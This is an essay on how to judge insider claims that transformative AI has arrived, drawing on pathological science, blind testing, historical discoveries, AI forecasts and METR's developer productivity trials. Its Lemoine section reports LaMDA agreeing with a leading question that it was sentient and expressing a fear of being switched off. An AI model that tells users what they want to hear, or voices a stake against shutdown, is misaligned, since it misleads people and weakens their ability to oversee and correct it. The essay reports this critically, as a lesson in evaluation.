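N-rays fit Langmuir's list perfectly because he derived it partly from them. Polywater and cold fusion are a fairer test because they came after his talk, and they match about half of the list well. LK-99 barely matches. OPERA matches even less, since the effect was six times the stated margin of error and the physicists offered neither a theory nor excuses. Anyone using the list as a checklist in September 2011 would have concluded that OPERA's neutrinos were probably faster than light.

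Langmuir's symptoms were always better suited to people misreading faint signals than to a contaminated sample or a loose cable.

### Bauer's objection

Henry Bauer, a chemist at Virginia Tech who turned to studying how science works, argued in 2002 that the work on N-rays, polywater and cold fusion was not clearly different from the work behind scientific revolutions, and that scientists should drop the phrase "pathological science". In a passage quoted by Cold Fusion Now, a website that promotes cold fusion, he writes that "many praised pieces of research satisfy one or more of Langmuir’s criteria". On this view, people call research pathological once they know its claim has failed, and then notice symptoms they would have overlooked if it had succeeded.

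He has a good case, because Langmuir looked only at failures and so could not know how often the same traits turn up in work that succeeds. The symptom about supporters is the plainest example. Ackermann mentions that the literature on pulsars, which are real, grew in its first two years in much the same explosive way as the literature on polywater. Only the decline distinguishes the two, and by then the question is settled, so this symptom can't help someone judge a new claim.

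Langmuir's symptom of fantastic theories does not help much either. A reader commented on Skepticblog (2012) that some of Newton's contemporaries called gravity "occult", and that relativity and quantum mechanics fit the symptom even better. The reader added that these theories won acceptance because their effects were large and clear, the opposite of Langmuir's first two symptoms. Whether to accept a strange theory depends on whether the evidence for it is strong.

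Columbia University's *Toward a general theory of pathological science* argues that established theory sometimes constrains researchers but more often protects them from mistakes, and that trouble tends to start when they leave their own field without learning enough about another. Pons and Fleischmann were fine electrochemists, but they were measuring neutrons, and an hour with a nuclear physicist could have saved them a lot of embarrassment. An AI engineer who announces that a model can do most paid work is in a similar position, since half of that claim is about work, which is outside the engineer's field.

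The other symptoms are still useful in narrower forms. Good scientists often claim great accuracy, but the warning sign in Blondlot's work was accuracy that his equipment could not have delivered, such as peaks a tenth of a millimetre apart from a slit thirty times as wide. The gamma-ray peak that was too narrow for its detector is the same kind of warning, so a version of this symptom does apply to cold fusion. Many real effects are faint at first but usually become clearer as instruments improve, so an effect that stays faint is a bad sign. The most useful of the six symptoms is probably the lack of any relation between the strength of the cause and the size of the effect. It has exceptions (in the photoelectric effect, brighter light does not give each electron more energy), but strengthening a real cause normally makes some measurable difference.

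Excuses need the most care because they can be true. Pethica's group might well have failed to make polywater at first for some trivial reason, and a scientist with a true claim would also say that a failed replication had used the wrong materials. The important thing is whether anyone tests the excuse. Wood found a way to test his hosts' eyes after they said his were insensitive, and Rousseau found an experiment for which cleanliness did not matter after polywater's supporters said their samples were clean.

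Rousseau condensed Langmuir's symptoms into two and added a third that he thinks matters most: the researchers never run the experiment that could disprove their claim, or don't accept the result when someone else runs it. Blondlot refused the sealed boxes, and Pons had no results from ordinary water to show. This symptom withstands Bauer's criticism better than any on Langmuir's list, because a listener can check for it on the day of the announcement, without knowing whether the claim will turn out to be true.

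### Blind tests

Wood's tricks in Nancy were blind tests, in which the observer does not know which answer would favour the claim. Langmuir's own example shows how easily the observer in such a test can pick up clues. In 1929 Bergen Davis and Arthur Barnes of Columbia University believed that alpha particles, which are helium nuclei, captured electrons only when the electrons moved at certain exact speeds. They thought that setting the voltage wrong by a hundredth of a volt would abolish the effect. Barnes sat in the dark counting tiny flashes on a screen while an assistant, Hull, adjusted the voltage.

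Langmuir visited and, without telling Barnes, gave Hull a written list of when to turn the voltage on and off. Barnes still got the right results. Then Langmuir noticed that Hull sat back in his chair whenever the voltage was off, since he had nothing to adjust, and that Barnes could just see him. Langmuir whispered to Hull to switch to a wrong voltage instead of turning it off, and to keep adjusting it just as carefully. From then on Barnes's counts had nothing to do with the voltage, and about half of the next twelve were right.

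Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube. Davis could not believe it, and a few days later he presented the results to the National Academy of Sciences as planned. In 1931 the two men reported that they could not reproduce the effect and that the power of suggestion might have influenced the counts.

Jacques Benveniste's laboratory in Paris went through something similar in 1988, after he reported in *Nature* that an allergen still affected blood cells when it had been diluted until no molecules were left. When three investigators had the cells counted by people who did not know which samples were which, the effect disappeared. Rousseau also notes that, in the earlier data, two counts of the same sample agreed more closely than chance allows. This did not happen when the staff counted blind, so they had evidently been correcting the second count towards the first without knowing it.

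Brockman and Goertzel reached very different opinions of GPT-6 Astra, and both knew which model they were using. Either may still be right, but neither opinion has been through the kind of check that Barnes failed.

Blinding protects only against the observer's expectations. OPERA's physicists hid the final answer from themselves until their analysis was complete, but the loose fibre still gave them a wrong result. Lippincott's spectrometer would have produced the same curve if a sceptic had run it. To find these errors, researchers had to change the supposed cause or measure with different equipment. They replaced ordinary water with heavy water, tested LK-99 without copper sulphide, and timed the neutrinos with a second detector that had its own clock.

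Even a successful blind test can mislead. Fred Allison, a physicist in Alabama, believed he could identify chemicals in extremely weak solutions from a tiny delay in the way a magnetic field affected light passing through them. He and his followers used this method to announce several new elements. The American Chemical Society had already decided to accept no more papers on the method. Then, according to Langmuir, colleagues gave Allison twenty or thirty secretly labelled solutions and he identified every one. The society published that result in its last paper on the method. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist, had spent three weeks with Allison, gone home, made the method work and used it to report a new form of hydrogen. Years later he told Langmuir that he had never been able to repeat the experiment and had no idea why.

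## When were insiders right before outsiders could check?

Some insiders have known something true for years while outsiders doubted it or had never heard of it. Dismissing every surprising announcement because of cases like N-rays and cold fusion would also lead to mistakes.

### The Wright brothers, 1903–1908

Orville and Wilbur Wright made their first powered flights at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903. Many of the newspaper reports that followed were fanciful and wrong, according to East Carolina University. Over the next two years the brothers flew from Huffman Prairie, a field near their home in Dayton, Ohio, and avoided reporters and photographers because they feared the press would discover how they controlled the machine.

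Early reports from Dayton about the Wright brothers' airplane were unimpressive. In June 1904 Scientific American described a trial held in "great secrecy", in which the machine rose, flew a short distance and dropped. The brothers blamed the engine, which was plausible, though it sounded like one of the excuses Langmuir described.

Amos Root, who published a magazine for beekeepers, drove 175 miles to watch the Wright brothers fly. On 20 September 1904 he saw their aeroplane fly a full circle and land where it had taken off, the first time they had managed this, according to Library of America's *A. I. Root, “The First Successful Trip of an Airship”* (2019). Root (1905) told his readers he had been under a promise of secrecy all summer. According to Root Candles' *Wright Brothers Story*, he had sent an account to a leading scientific magazine and got no reply, so he printed it himself in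 *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. The Library of Congress calls his magazine's coverage the only accurate reporting on the flights of 1904 and 1905.

By 5 October 1905 the Wright brothers had flown 24½ miles in a single flight. Howard Meyers, a Dayton man who watched one of their long flights, wrote that the machine stayed up for about 23 minutes, covered about 15 miles and came down only because a bearing overheated.

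In January 1906 Scientific American nevertheless published an article titled *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Fabled Performances* (1906), based on a letter from the Wrights printed in a French motoring publication. The magazine explained its doubts in April, in *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances* (1906). Many people found it incredible that anyone could fly a new machine for nearly six months near a large city without the news getting out. The brothers had also refused to make a statement and had named only a few witnesses. A German aeronautical journal called their claims an American "bluff".

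The Wrights were trying to sell their machine to the French government for military use and did not yet have a patent, so they released no photographs or data that a rival could copy. Outsiders could not easily tell this secrecy from that of an inventor whose machine did not work.

In March 1906 the Wright brothers gave the Aero Club of America the names of seventeen witnesses. Scientific American sent all seventeen a list of questions and got eleven replies. Its editor also asked Octave Chanute, an engineer who knew the brothers' work, to verify a statement he had made in a German journal (*Chanute on the Wright Brothers' Achievement in Aerial Navigation*, 1906). By December the magazine had published the editorial *Genesis of the First Successful Aeroplane* (1906).

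The magazine settled the matter by mail within a few weeks. The witnesses needed no special training, because anyone can see whether a man is in the air, and a 23-minute flight is easy to observe. The editors had given too much weight to the lack of news. Silence is strong evidence against a claim only if the news would have got out if the claim were true. The Wrights were trying to keep their flights quiet, and even so, Root's article had been in print for a year.

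Most people had to wait longer to see for themselves. In a later statement, reprinted alongside *Recent Experiments of the Brothers Wright* (1906), the brothers said they spent two years building machines and making business arrangements to exploit their patent. Correspondents and photographers covered their test flights in North Carolina in May 1908, according to Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago* (1908). Later that year and in 1909, the brothers flew before American officials in Washington and several European heads of state. They did not publish a popular account that went beyond bare results until *The Wright Brothers' Aeroplane* in September 1908, when they already had a contract with the United States government.

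### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Public-key cryptography lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. Previously, two people had to share a secret key before they could write to each other safely. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, a practical way to implement the idea.

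James Ellis had proposed the same idea in 1970 at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and called it "non-secret encryption". His colleague Clifford Cocks worked out what was essentially RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson then found a method very like Diffie and Hellman's. GCHQ did not tell the public until December 1997, when it began to release six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had invented the method in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

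By then outsiders had used the mathematics for twenty years and knew it worked. They had to rely on GCHQ's own files only for the dates.

GCHQ claimed nothing in the 1970s, so outsiders had no claim to doubt. The case shows that a closed organisation can have a capability without leaving any public trace, and an AI laboratory with an unreleased model could do the same. But an organisation without a secret capability would leave no trace of one either, so silence isn't evidence of a secret breakthrough. Outsiders also caught up fairly quickly, matching Ellis's work in six years and Cocks's in four.

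### Quasicrystals

On 8 April 1982, Dan Shechtman, an Israeli scientist on sabbatical at the US National Bureau of Standards, examined an alloy of aluminium and manganese under an electron microscope and saw a pattern with fivefold symmetry, meaning that it looked the same after a fifth of a turn. At the time, scientists defined a crystal as a structure that repeats at regular intervals. Such a structure cannot have fivefold symmetry, for much the same reason that regular pentagons cannot tile a floor without leaving gaps. Shechtman told Nordic Life Science, in *Dan Shechtman*, that every crystal observed since 1912 had fitted the definition and that people thought the field had nothing new left in it.

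The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings recount that the head of Dan Shechtman's research group handed him a crystallography textbook and, a few days later, asked him to leave the group. *Quasicrystal discovery bags 2011 chemistry Nobel* (Banks, 2011) reports that one journal rejected his paper on the grounds that it would not interest physicists. He published in November 1984, two and a half years after discovering quasicrystals.

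Scientists around the world soon wrote to tell Shechtman that they had repeated his experiment. Opposition was still fierce, led by Linus Pauling, a winner of two Nobel Prizes, who said there were no quasicrystals, "only quasi-scientists". Technion's *The Nobel Laureate of Former Disgrace* describes a serious argument the critics also made, that only electron microscopes had shown the pattern, not X-rays, and that Shechtman might have mistaken two ordinary structures for a single new one.

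This resembles the objection that discredited polywater, where everybody who repeated the work had repeated the same mistake. It could also be tested. In 1987 colleagues in France and Japan grew quasicrystals large enough to examine with X-rays, and the X-rays showed the same forbidden symmetry. Pauling never accepted the finding, but crystallographers later rewrote their definition of a crystal, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

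### Premature discovery

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent had described this kind of resistance in 1972. He called a discovery premature if scientists cannot connect its implications, by a series of simple logical steps, to what they already accept. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA can carry hereditary traits from one bacterium to another. Avery's evidence was good, and geneticists knew about it. But most biologists thought DNA was a monotonous repetition of the same four units, so they could not see how it could carry information. For years, few built on his work.

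The Wrights' claim lacked only evidence. It fitted what engineers already knew about gliders and engines, so letters from witnesses were enough to establish it. Shechtman had evidence from the start, but it contradicted the textbooks, and more pictures of the same pattern would not have resolved the contradiction. Two theorists, Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt, helped by publishing an explanation within weeks of his paper. They showed that atoms could form an orderly pattern that never repeats.

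Premature reports can also be false. One of Stent's examples was the report that untrained animals could acquire a memory from molecules taken from trained ones. Later experimenters mostly failed to reproduce this result. Stent thought scientists had acted reasonably in setting such reports aside.

An AI executive who compares himself to Shechtman has probably picked the wrong case. No accepted theory rules out AGI the way crystallography ruled out fivefold symmetry. Brockman and Huang faced doubt in September 2026 largely because they gave no definition or test, whereas Shechtman published a diffraction pattern that other laboratories could reproduce.

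### How LIGO tested its own staff

LIGO is a pair of observatories in Washington State and Louisiana that look for gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time that Einstein's theory predicts. Their detectors measure movements about a ten-thousandth the width of a proton. Since hardly anyone else had equipment that could confirm a detection, LIGO and its European partner Virgo had to find a way to check their own results.

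The two collaborations agreed that a few chosen members could secretly add false signals to the data, or add none, and seal the answer in an envelope. On 16 September 2010 a strong signal appeared that rose in pitch, as expected from two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together. According to LIGO, the scientists alerted telescopes, spent months looking for faults and calculated that chance noise would imitate the signal about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper, a separate committee checked it, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room and another 100 on video, they opened the envelope and learned that the chosen members had added the signal.

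The analysts thought they had seen two black holes in the constellation Canis Major, but according to the envelope, the planted signal was meant to represent a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else in the sky. Within hours they traced the difference to two bugs in the software that had planted the signal. Once they allowed for the bugs, their analysis gave the right answer.

*Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO* (Weinstein, 2017) explains why LIGO's practice of secretly injecting fake signals worked against bias. Scientists knew that the signal could be either real or fake, which tempered both hopes of a Nobel Prize and the assumption that it was fake. The secrecy depended on honour, since any member willing to break the rules could have found traces of the injection in LIGO's records.

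On 14 September 2015 another signal arrived. Keith Riles of the University of Michigan also thought it was a test, until he heard on a conference call that the injection team had planted nothing. Riles remembers Weinstein asking for confirmation. Members checked the data channel that would have recorded an injection and found it empty. They also considered whether a disaffected former employee could have planted the signal, but could not work out how anyone would have hidden the evidence.

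The analysts still had to rule out coincidental noise. A real wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the two sites, so they shifted one detector's data in time by more than that and counted how often the two sets of data still seemed to match. All such matches had to be accidents. After repeating this with many different shifts, they put the chance that noise had produced the signal at less than two in ten million. They published on 11 February 2016, five months after the signal arrived.

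An AI lab could run a simple version of this test by giving its staff last year's model under the new model's name and asking them whether AGI has arrived.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Insiders who make arrival claims often also make forecasts, and forecasts with dates are easier to check. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months.

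He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry's, the forecast almost certainly failed. Nolan (2026) cites a January 2026 study in *Science* in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*. The study found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions it examined from American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read the forecast more charitably in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, as a claim about Anthropic's own code. Anthropic later published its own figures in *When AI builds itself*, and more in its share prospectus, which Europa Press covered in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

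| Date | AI's share of Anthropic's code | Source and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Anthropic, merged code |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research's estimate, merged lines |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Company spokesperson, quoted by Nolan |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic, merged lines |
| September 2026 | More than 90% | Prospectus, quoted by Europa Press, code contributions |

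The measures differ, but AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026 at the latest, a year after Amodei's deadline. He was still closer than most people who laughed at him, given how small the share was when he made the forecast. The blog Daring Fireball had marked the forecast on a calendar, expecting to laugh at it. A year later, its post *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI might well be writing 90% of all new code.

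The forecast was also less important than it seemed. Redwood Research guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

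Amodei's error about the present matters more for judging an arrival claim than his forecast that came true late. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams". Redwood Research, which had also talked to Anthropic employees, concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had full access to the company's information, and the company could have counted the lines of code.

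### Other forecasts, and who did best

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026. It counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Amodei's, Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The ledger grades a forecast that came true a year late the same as one that never came true. Other forecasts are still open, including Amodei's statement in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all software engineering from start to finish, which gives him until January 2027.

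In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compares several groups' expectations of AI progress over 18 months. He finds that the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things that leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months, and Amodei's 90% prediction fits the slow end of that range. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had reason to favor this conclusion, though he also reports that his own forecasts were too low.

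The evidence about experts and superforecasters is firmer because the Forecasting Research Institute wrote its questions in 2022, before anyone knew the answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four questions about AI, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For olympiad gold by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. But across all 38 settled questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

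The institute's newer panel, introduced with 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), also seems to be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert answered 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel's median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

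Some outsiders forecast AI progress fairly accurately. When Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median forecasts were right or fairly close on four benchmarks and about 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, a test of hacking skill. Former insiders can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they later raised the estimate to 75%.

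A listener who took laboratory leaders' dates and added a year would have been more accurate lately than one who assumed the leaders exaggerate wildly. But those forecasts were about benchmarks and code, and their record may not carry over to AGI. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, no expert can have a track record of predicting AGI itself.

### Why famous cases give no base rate

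It would help to know what share of surprising insider claims turn out to be true. We can't estimate this from famous cases, because people remember them for how they ended. Cold fusion is famous because it failed publicly, and the Wrights because they succeeded at something important. Hardly anyone remembers the inventors who falsely said they had flown, or the surprising results that other laboratories confirmed within a month.

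Suppose insiders made 1,000 surprising claims and 50 were true. If historians retold the five best stories about true claims and the five best about false ones, a reader would think such claims were true half the time, when the real figure was one in twenty. Secrecy adds to this bias because a secret project that fails has little chance of becoming a famous story, whereas GCHQ eventually released the papers about its success.

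To find a base rate, somebody would have to list every claim that met a fixed rule, on the day it was made, and follow each one until it was settled. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this with its 2022 questions. AI Forecast Ledger's score of one in five is much less useful, because the site picks what it calls the "loudest" predictions and has settled only five. A list of arrival claims would also have to record what each speaker meant by AGI, or nobody could mark the claims true or false.

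## Can an honest insider misjudge what a system does?

When Amodei told Benioff that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code, he probably believed it. An honest person with full access can misjudge a system in several ways. Psychologists have studied some of them for more than a century, and since 2025 researchers have measured how much programmers misjudge the help they get from AI.

### Wanting a conclusion to be true

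Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach. In her account, their desires affect how they search their memories and weigh the evidence, but they can't believe anything they like because they still need a justification that seems reasonable.

In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who had nothing to fear from the article, showed no such difference. The women who doubted the article presumably thought they had noticed real weaknesses in its evidence.

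Kunda's condition is easy to meet in an argument about AGI. Nobody could seriously believe that a pocket calculator qualifies, however much they wanted to have built AGI. But with several respectable definitions and many benchmarks to choose from, an engineer can usually make a decent case that a modern model is AGI or that it isn't, whichever they want to believe.

### A letter or a number

Balcetis and Dunning (2006), in *See What You Want to See*, tested whether wishes affect what people say they have just seen. They told 88 Cornell students that a computer would decide whether each of them had to drink fresh orange juice or a lumpy, green, foul-smelling "organic veggie smoothie". For some students a letter on the screen meant juice, and for the rest a number did. For 0.4 seconds the computer showed a figure that could be read as B or 13, and then it appeared to crash. The experimenter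 asked the students what it had shown.

Balcetis and Dunning excluded 25 students, most of whom had noticed that the figure was ambiguous. Among the remaining students, 25 hoped for a letter, and 18 of them reported a B and none a 13. The other 38 hoped for a number, and 23 of them reported a 13 and nine a B. The students who reported neither said they saw nothing. Of those who reported a B or a 13, 82% reported the one that would get them orange juice.

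To check whether the students had been lying, the researchers gave 28 others the same choice of drinks but showed them an unmistakable B or 13. All 28 reported it correctly. In another experiment, 79 students saw a drawing that could be a horse or a seal, then classified it by clicking on one of two labels. A hidden camera showed that their eyes tended to go first to the label they wanted. Still, 58% of the students who needed a sea creature reported a horse.

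The test with the clear figures is probably the most useful of these for judging claims that transformative AI has arrived. Nobody misreported a plain letter, even to avoid the smoothie. Similarly, an insider's hopes should have little effect on a report that a program passed 90 of its 100 tests, but much more on an opinion about whether the program is as capable as a person.

Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), argue that experiments like these don't show that wishes change what people see. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of beliefs, desires or moods on perception, and found none of them compelling. One of their objections, quoted in Discover, is that a change in what people report may reflect "changes in judgment, rather than perception". On this view, the students who hoped for a letter may have seen the same thing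 as the others but interpreted it in their own favour. Balcetis and Dunning had used the hidden camera partly to answer this sort of doubt, reasoning that a first glance comes too early for conscious calculation. But a quick glance could follow a quick judgement, so the camera doesn't settle the dispute.

Who is right hardly matters for arrival claims, since calling a system AGI is a judgement anyway, but it does affect what can be done about the bias. If wishes altered perception, an observer who looked again would be fooled again. Someone who saw correctly but judged too kindly can go back to the evidence with stricter criteria. AI laboratories are in a better position to do this than Blondlot was with his N-rays, because they can save a model's answers. An outsider who doesn't know which model wrote them can then grade them against criteria written beforehand.

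### Expectations that change the result

In an experiment Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published in 1963, observers' expectations affected their rats' performance as well as their own opinions. Twelve psychology students each trained five rats in a maze. All the rats were of the same strain, but six students were told that theirs had been bred to do well in mazes, and the other six that theirs had been bred to do badly. Rosenthal and Jacobson report in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (1968) that the supposedly bright rats did better from the start, and that some of the supposedly dull ones would not even leave the starting position. The students with "bright" rats also said they had handled them more, and more gently.

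If gentler handling explains the difference, these students saw a real difference that they had helped to create. The same thing could easily happen with AI. An engineer who believes in a model will rewrite a failed request, give the model better tools and try again, while a doubter may stop after one bad answer. Both can then accurately report what happened. Brockman and Goertzel may disagree about GPT-6 Astra partly because they used it differently.

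Observers can also supply the answers themselves without noticing. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, had a horse called Hans that seemed to read, count and do sums, and gave its answers by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1907), Pfungst describes testing the horse by alternating questions the questioner knew the answer to with questions nobody present knew the answer to.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody present knew it |
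|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total.

Pfungst then put large blinders on the horse. It gave two correct answers in the 35 tests where it certainly could not see the questioner, and got 89% right in the 56 where it could. Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. Questioners unknowingly bent forward very slightly after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up slightly when the horse reached the right number. Pfungst did this too, and people who had not been told about the movement never noticed it, however closely they watched him.

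Von Osten had his own theory that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question. In 20 trials he blocked the supposed sound, for instance by closing his nose and mouth, and 95% of the horse's answers were wrong. In 28 trials he let the sound through, and every answer was right. Pfungst repeated these trials, got correct answers even with the sound blocked, and attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Almost all of von Osten's 48 results fit his false theory, probably because he moved his head when he expected Hans to succeed.

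People who work with AI can give this kind of help in more obvious ways. A programmer who already knows the solution may tell a model to reconsider each wrong answer and then accept the right one. Someone who doesn't know the solution should ask the questions instead, to show how much of the success is due to the model. Unlike Hans, AI systems do well on many such tests. Nobody could have leaked the answer to OpenAI's internal model when it produced its Navier–Stokes proof, because the answer wasn't yet known.

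### Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had started talking to it the previous autumn to check whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. "I know a person when I talk to it," he said. The newspaper reported that he had reached this conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and then tried to run experiments to prove it.

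Lemoine's main evidence was an edited transcript in which LaMDA described its feelings and a fear of being switched off. But near the start of the conversation, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked whether that was true, and LaMDA agreed. LaMDA had learned from huge amounts of human writing and dialogue to give replies that fit the conversation, and agreeing with Lemoine was such a reply.

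The *Post*'s reporter, Nitasha Tiku, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine said this was because Tiku had never treated LaMDA like a person, so it thought she wanted it to be a robot. He was probably close to the truth, but his explanation applies equally well to the answers LaMDA gave him.

Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's evidence and found that it did not support him, though the company had its own reasons for wanting the matter closed. It put him on leave and dismissed him in July. Tiku's conversation shows that LaMDA's statements about itself depended on who was asking, so they could not settle whether it had feelings.

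Ability is much easier to test than sentience, because a tester can check whether a model can do accountancy by giving it some accounts. But an engineer who calls a model AGI after weeks of rewarding conversation, without setting it any such tasks, is relying on much the same kind of evidence as Lemoine did.

### METR's trial of 16 programmers

Programmers who use AI at work seem well placed to know whether it saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at the evaluation group METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The trial recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

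The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do anyway and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. The researchers then allowed or forbade AI on each task at random, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. The developers usually recorded their screens, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

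The developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The researchers also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, some from leading AI laboratories, to predict the result. The economists expected tasks to take 39% less time and the machine learning experts 38% less, so both groups were further off than the developers.

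The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long individual tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so their mistake was mainly about AI. They had also recorded the time for every task themselves, and those times, taken together, contradicted what they believed.

The screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking what it produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

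The trial was small, and METR later gave a range of 2% to 39% for the slowdown. Becker and colleagues also warned against applying the result to other kinds of programming. These developers knew their code extremely well, which left AI less room to help, and a beginner or someone starting a new project might have gained a lot. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is harder to dismiss, because both figures describe the same people doing the same work.

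### The follow-up, and why it was hard to run

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR reports these results as a "speedup of -18%" and "-4%", and the minus signs are easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, states that the estimate for the original group was essentially unchanged, but it had gone from a slowdown to a probable speedup.

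METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much the speedup had grown.

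The first trial had a milder version of this problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, or large open-ended ones, where AI might have helped more. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst tried to estimate how much speedup such choices had hidden in the second trial. Assumptions chosen to favour AI gave a speedup of 20%, compared with METR's overall figure of about 6%, but the analyst does not offer 20% as a best guess.

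A programmer who felt 20% faster in early 2025 was probably wrong, though the same feeling may have been accurate a year later. In both periods, the feeling was a poor guide to actual speed.

### What staff say and what they produce

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI sped up their work, and the median answer was three times as fast. When METR asked instead how much AI increased the value of their work, the median fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people take on less valuable tasks when AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, even though the display was hardly worth building.

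METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. METR weakly favors the first explanation.

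Anthropic has also surveyed its staff. *Vibe Coding* notes that the company reported a large self-assessed gain in productivity and a rise in pull requests, which are batches of code that a programmer submits for colleagues to approve. The rise in pull requests is weak support for the self-assessed gain because it measures how much code people produce, and Anthropic itself believes this measure overstates productivity.

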